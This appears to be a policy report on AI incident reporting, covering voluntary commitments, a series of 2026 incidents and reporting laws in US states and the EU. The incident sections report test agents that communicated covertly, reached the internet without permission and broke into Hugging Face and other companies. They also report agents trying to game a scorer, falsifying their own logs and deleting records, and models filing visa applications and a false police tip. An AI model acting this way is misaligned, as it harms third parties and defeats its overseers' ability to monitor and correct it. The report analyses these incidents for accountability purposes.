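A company could avoid the commitments by not signing. Seamans noted in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were absent from the first group. Apple joined a year later, but xAI never did. Fist was less concerned in 2023, because the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build frontier systems. That argument has weakened since then, as the Future of Life Institute now considers xAI and several Chinese developers worth grading too.

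Harris (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies that restrain themselves lose ground to competitors. His example was Facebook, which set out in 2018 to show fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok took over the market for viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram later brought such videos back to compete. He called the White House commitments "positive steps" but "not enough."

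Signatories could also drop a practice later, and the compliance study cannot show whether any did, because it records a single moment. More recent evidence comes from the companies' own safety policies, which are separate from the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. In its February 2026 revision, for instance, Anthropic replaced some binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it did not promise to follow alone.

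Some of the companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors. A pause by one developer may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on, so there is a reasonable case for letting companies revise their promises. But the same reasoning also supports rules that cover every developer. The competitor argument is weaker for incident reporting, because sending a report burdens a company much less than halting development, though a company that reports when its rivals don't still faces the bad publicity alone.

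### Promises that restated existing practice

Denton also predicted that "everything will continue on essentially as normal". If companies promised only what they already did, they could keep every promise without making anyone safer. Some of the commitments were already in the companies' interest. Fist pointed out that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, so developers had an obvious financial reason to protect the weights.

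Nobody has shown how much the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, so a high score could reflect practices that were already in place. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the gap reflects which companies signed first rather than the effect of signing. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, an anniversary survey by *MIT Technology Review* found more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

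A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful. Critics can quote it if the company stops, and newer companies can learn from it what others expect of them. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the commitments had served as a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. These benefits are plausible, but no one has measured them.

### No duty to disclose bad news

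The companies promised to publish information about new models, and some also chose to publish regular reports on misuse. By February 2026 OpenAI had issued nine reports on malicious uses of its AI, describing the influence campaigns and hacking groups it had disrupted. Anthropic published similar reports on people who tried to exploit its models. These reports are valuable to security researchers, but most describe wrongdoing by outsiders that the company has stopped. It would be much more awkward for a company to report that its own model had escaped its controls.

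In 2024, Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, described what fuller reporting would contain. Developers would report near misses and incidents in which a system caused death, serious injury, damage to infrastructure or other concrete harm. They would also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, and cases in which their internal safeguards had failed or they had chosen not to use them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive this information. To encourage companies to take part, a developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. The 2023 commitments asked companies to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities, but did not require them to report incidents or near misses.

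The compliance study scored only what the companies had promised, so it cannot test this criticism directly. One hint is that OpenAI, which no company outscored, did not earn the point for reporting its flagship model's limitations. The Future of Life Institute's findings are more relevant. In late 2025, none of the five leading Western developers it examined had a published process for reporting serious incidents.

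Without such a process, each company decides when to disclose a failure and whom to tell. None of OpenAI's 2023 promises, for example, ruled out its month-long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Silence can also delay laws requiring disclosure, because legislators can respond to a near miss only if they hear about it. Bill Drexel of CNAS observed in 2023 that near misses had often been essential to winning political support for restraining dangerous technologies.

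## The AI incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

In 2026, AI models under test broke into real organisations' computer systems, filed visa applications on a live government website and sent a false tip to the police. The models' developers usually found out weeks or months later. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected and reported an attack before the developer did.

### The breach of Hugging Face

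On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and had already told law enforcement. It was still checking whether the breach affected customers' data, and it did not know which AI model the agents ran on.

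The company's investigators used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. A smaller victim without its own computing power might have taken much longer to work out what had happened.

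The agents belonged to OpenAI, which acknowledged on 21 July that they had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

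The same report describes a series of earlier warnings:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | An internal team saw signs of both late in the month |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
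| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 17 July | | OpenAI had read Hugging Face's notice and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
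| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally", but according to the August report, it found the breach of Hugging Face while investigating something else. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the breach. OpenAI's staff then came across Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that it had found one of OpenAI's hostnames in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

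OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and nearly eight weeks since OpenAI's own staff had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is the clearest example, because the responders had already worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and this was partly a failure of reporting inside the company.

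OpenAI's agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts in May, when, during an unrelated task, they found six users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July breach.

Both companies revised their public statements as they learned more. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction with a detailed timeline and findings on customer content. Fortune (2026) described it as a 23-page report. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets and the role of some third parties. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

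When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the breach in July, outsiders did not know how OpenAI had detected it, how long that had taken or whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered most of these questions five weeks after its first admission. GovAI reports that OpenAI also notified EU authorities. California officials, however, said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

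### METR's investigation and its limits

The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They were not paid, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

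OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found the message board and used it to communicate. About 700 of those later joined the attack on Hugging Face. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had written in July that the models were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. By the time of the attack, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed their main reason for the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found,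 so the attack gained the agents nothing.

The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. Anyone investigating a similar incident would need other records to check the transcripts against.

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine as 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week of it. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and its plans for preventing another breach. METR could therefore report in detail on what the agents did, but it could not assess why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June or why the company took until 20 July to contact Hugging Face. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the reasons.

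OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

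Access improved during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the team back twice to clarify how it had selected the data and to provide a more complete set of transcripts. A small part of the agents' activity was still missing. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its counts are estimates.

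### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three break-ins by the next. It notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

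All three cases arose in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, obtaining credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

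The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have learned of it without Anthropic's review.

The review also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic came across more test runs with internet access, one of which contained the break-in. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case of similar or greater severity.

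The second search found all four known break-ins again, which is some evidence that it worked. But it relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models. Anthropic separately found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developer intends. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote when making claims about what Claude believed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July. Anthropic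 had published the first account quickly, and anyone who read only that one would have had too favourable a view of the incidents.

It is still unclear whether anyone could have caught the break-ins sooner. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, again asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, because the company's first reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic had said in July that neither firm knew about the open internet connection until the review, but someone could have seen odd network traffic without knowing the cause.

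METR is to investigate all four break-ins under an agreement with Anthropic that appears broader than the one it had with OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

### Cases from other testers and developers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered one of the summer's incidents and disclosed it on 4 August. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The institute had deliberately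 given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so this failure differed from those in Anthropic's own tests.

OpenAI disclosed another incident on 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had paused an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An OpenAI agent also carried out the Medicare breach in Australia.

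Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Visa applications and a false homicide tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents that it considered less severe. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a report covering four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting forms the models should not have submitted and bypassing restrictions on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, which responded by calling on all AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Anthropic did not name the organisations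 involved because some had asked it not to.

These incidents included the 20 visa applications, one from May and 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If someone had noticed the first application when the model filed it, Anthropic would have had about three months to correct the test before the model filed the rest. Hoefer reports that the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems.

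Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the false police tip, so such incidents are not confined to the most capable systems. According to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), the tip reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July through a website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case". The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area and left the name and contact fields blank.

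Anthropic noticed the false tip in late September and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip arrived. The police made the incident public on 9 October, apparently before Anthropic had published its own report, and criticised the delay. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources (Bonifacic, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). An unsigned tip from a model looks much like one from a person, so the police had little chance of identifying the source themselves.

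### How long each step took

The table compares the cases for which enough dates are public.

| Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI also told EU authorities | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
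| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models, from April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | None mentioned in the July account | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, August | By September | None mentioned in the September account | Anthropic, September |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against real targets in a UK government test | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | The tester was a government body | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August |
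| 20 visa applications, May and August | Anthropic, by early October | Anthropic told the State Department | As left; White House also briefed | Anthropic, October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic, late September | 7 October | As left; White House also briefed | Police, 9 October |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic told the victims of its first three break-ins within three days of identifying them, but the oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months. In the Philadelphia case, detection took about ten weeks and notification another week or two.

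All the cases in the table arose in testing, and the models often lacked the safeguards that the public versions have. No injuries are known. The harm was mostly stolen data and credentials, deleted records, and the time victims spent investigating and repairing the damage. This is far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the state reporting laws mainly address.

GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government testers. Reporting laws were already in force in some places, but none of these incidents first became public through a legally required report.

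### Why the known cases are not a representative sample

An incident becomes public only if someone detects it and decides to disclose it. Anthropic found its break-ins because it searched for them, and it began searching only after a competitor's failure made the news. A developer that has never searched its records has little to disclose. Searches are also more likely to find some kinds of incident than others. Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the internet, so it was less likely to find one that had damaged files inside the company.

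Victims are an unreliable source too. Hugging Face had a security team and its own AI-assisted monitoring, while at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked noticed nothing. A victim that detects an intrusion may still not know that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was.

Disclosure depends on the company. Anthropic accounts for most of the rows in the table, which could mean that its models misbehave more often or, equally, that it searched harder and published more. All the cases described here involve models from four American companies, but this is not evidence that models from xAI or the Chinese developers behave better.

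Other counts suggest the published cases are a small fraction of the total. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in a separate report on frontier risks, according to The Decoder. On 26 September, Axios reported on thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these were presumably minor, and the total depends heavily on what each company counts as an incident.

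The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's first review, in which six of 141,006 test runs (about one in 23,500) led to a break-in. The review missed at least one other case and covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In those tests, the models were told to attack a target and ran without their usual safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

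## Reporting laws in US states and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require companies to report serious incidents only if they train the largest models. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for general-purpose models, with a computing-power threshold one-tenth as high.

| Law | Enacted | Reporting duty applies from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
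| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office |

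The EU duty was binding but only weakly enforceable in its first year, because the Act gave the Commission no power to fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the state laws came about

California's law, SB 53, followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis of SB 53. Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's final hearing. They removed independent audits, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported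 the bill, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for the government to check their claims. On this view, incident reports matter partly because they will help legislators decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

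New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul negotiated changes both before and after she signed it that December. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full chronology. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original bill's conditions for covering a model included a computing cost of more than $100 million for training. The final version dropped the cost condition and copied California's definitions almost word for word.

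New York is still building the office that will read the reports, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor announced its first full-time hire on 21 September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the Attorney General announced that a separate unit would enforce the law and was already hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers pay for the oversight through a levy, so the office should be able to grow. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information gathered after an incident.

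The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in late May, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires the audits that California removed. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks and public reports, which does not include the duty to report incidents. An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own published procedure for identifying and responding to incidents. This might reveal an unreported incident, but the auditor is not explicitly required to look for one.

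Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an emerging patchwork. The first description is closer on who must report, because the laws define a frontier developer in nearly identical words, but their deadlines, recipients and audit requirements differ.

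All three laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, once state officials have designated one. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois could accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

### Who must report under the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an existing model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold.

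A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large.

The revenue line does not affect the duty to report incidents. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, the term these laws use for a reportable event, and every frontier developer must also publish basic information about each new model and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers have further duties:

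- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and then follow it. In Illinois this starts in 2028.
- They must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.
- In New York and Illinois, they must register and help pay for oversight.

California and New York require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. The Illinois bill made the same distinction as it moved through the legislature. A start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed a critical safety incident would be breaking the law, but the Attorney General could not fine it under these penalty clauses.

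New York adds two limits of its own. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the law, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This probably excludes few leading models, because their developers sell access nationwide. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. California's law has no such exemption. Few universities can currently afford to train a model above the threshold, but one that did could have to report an incident in California and not in New York.

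### Who must report under the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

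The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic-risk model. An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The duty to report serious incidents applies to any company that places a designated or presumed systemic-risk model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whatever its revenue.

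Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a single model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in both Germany and California. The company would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office because the model is over the EU's threshold. It would have no duty to report the same incident in California, where the model is under the threshold and the company is therefore not a frontier developer, despite its revenue. If the company later used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on the model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the California law would apply as well.

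The Hugging Face breach shows that the EU AI Act can apply to an American company's internal testing. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report, but warn that it may not require one for future incidents.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure. That duty depends on what a system is for, so it can apply to a small company using a small model.

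### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to track and report incidents. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups.

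Companies must report serious incidents whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they are meeting their duties under the Act, while other companies must persuade the Commission that they are doing so by other adequate means. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025 but must still report serious incidents involving any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU.

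Signing the Code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Under the Act, only a formal European standard can create a presumption of compliance, and the Code is used until one exists. Companies still have a reason to sign, since following a method the Commission has already judged adequate is easier than defending a different one. The White House commitments of 2023 offered no similar advantage because they were not tied to any binding duty.

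Australia has so far only proposed national standards. China requires generative AI providers to report unlawful content and network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but neither duty is specific to frontier models.

### Whether coverage should depend on compute and size

Critics of the state laws argue that a threshold based on training compute misses much of the danger. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this argument about New York's RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. Their summary of the act includes features of the earlier bill, such as the training-cost test and regular audits, that the final law omits. This doesn't weaken their main argument, because the final law still relies on compute.

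Part of Matias and Zhang's argument concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. The developer of an open model usually can't see what people do with it, so a reporting duty on the developer alone will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on a model and companies that use those products.

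They also object that compute is a poor indicator of how dangerous an agent is. The risk depends on how independently the agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has, and they would write those criteria into the law. They report that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. They add that Muse, a system for agents that Meta released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

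The state laws partly cover agents. If an agent runs on a frontier model, the model's developer must report any critical safety incident it discovers, even if another company built the agent. The laws place no duty on that other company, which is more likely to notice the problem. Members of the public can also submit reports in all three states, but officials are required to review only reports from developers.

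The main defence of narrow coverage is that it spares small firms. California's legislature wrote in the law that it wanted to warn of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models might in future pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

This defence works better for some duties than for others. Writing a safety framework or paying for an annual audit costs money every year, even if nothing goes wrong. A firm has to write an incident report only after an incident, and the states require only a short one. The cost of monitoring for incidents is harder to avoid. A broad duty would also burden the authorities. An office that made its first full-time hire in September could not read reports from every business that uses an agent, unless the law limited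 reports to severe events.

Compute is also practical to use as a threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, and so knows whether the law will apply. Autonomy and deployment context are closer to what makes an agent dangerous, but a company could argue for months about whether its product was autonomous enough to count. The EU's combination seems a reasonable compromise, because compute settles most cases and the Commission can add a model based on its autonomy, tools or number of users. But this depends on regulators noticing such a model before something goes wrong.

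### Frontier models below the threshold

Even for the leading developers, 10^26 operations may become the wrong threshold. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act does not equip New York to deal with the risks from more efficient models. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models unless training runs keep growing.

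A company with one model above the threshold, released or not, is a frontier developer under the state laws. But the reporting duty covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so the company would not have to report a disaster under these laws if it was caused by one of its models trained below the threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report such incidents voluntarily, but New York's law doesn't mention them.

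Outsiders may struggle to tell which models the laws cover, because the public reports the laws require don't have to state how much compute a model used. A state investigating an unreported incident might have to obtain the company's training records just to establish that the law applied. The EU's lower threshold reduces this problem for the most capable models, because many that fall below 10^26 operations probably still exceed 10^25.

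The states could close this gap by requiring each frontier developer to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. This would not extend the laws to any more companies, including small firms, but it would not answer the objection about open models and agents built by others.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including the threshold. It must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change who was covered. Under the final law, the department can only advise, so the legislature would have to vote on any change.

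## What the US federal government asks for and what would bind companies

As of early December 2026, no federal law specific to AI required developers to report incidents. In October the Trump administration told AI companies that notification was "not optional", but it cited no statute and named no penalty. Members of Congress had proposed several binding reporting requirements, but none had passed.

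The legal source of a federal demand determines whether it binds a company. Congress can create a duty by statute, and an agency can fill in the details by regulation if the statute gives it that power. A company can also take on a duty by contract, for example when it sells software to a government department. An executive order mainly instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only by using a power that Congress has granted. Accords and press statements create no legal duty by themselves.

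| Federal step | Date | What it asks about incidents | Legal force on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Nothing; it required reports on training and safety tests | Binding under the Defense Production Act until January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Better incident response by federal agencies | None |
| Order on advanced AI, and its testing framework | June–August 2026 | No process for public incident reports | None |
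| Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Companies fix problems and report them to their own boards | None |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | 9 October 2026 | Immediate disclosure | No statute or penalty cited |
| Deadlines under the Accord | 3 December 2026 | Nothing | None |

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 is the only step in the table whose demands on developers rest on a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence, and it makes wilful refusal a crime. Biden used it to require regular reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

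These companies had to tell the Commerce Department what models they were training and how they protected that work from theft or sabotage. They also had to report who held the models' weights, how the models performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to make the models safer.

The order did not require frontier developers to report incidents. If a model kept trying to escape during red-teaming, its developer would have had to include that in its test results, so the government might have learned about the tendency, but it would not have received notice of a particular break-in. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring quarterly reports, so a test result from early July might not have reached the government until October. The order did plan a system for tracking harm from AI in hospitals and clinics, which suggests that its drafters had considered incident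 reporting but did not apply it to frontier developers.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its rules. The reporting duty rested on a statute, but only the order had applied that statute to AI reporting, so the next president could end the duty without Congress.

### Voluntary testing and an unpublished framework

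The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies add AI to their standards and playbooks for responding to cyberattacks, and that they encourage companies to share information about flaws in AI systems. It also proposed a centre for exchanging intelligence on AI security threats. These recommendations were for agencies, so a developer that did not disclose an incident would not have violated any of them.

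The administration concentrated on testing models before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, would assess the models' capabilities and security.

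In early June, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* extended this approach. Officials then drew up a framework under which companies could submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. They reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

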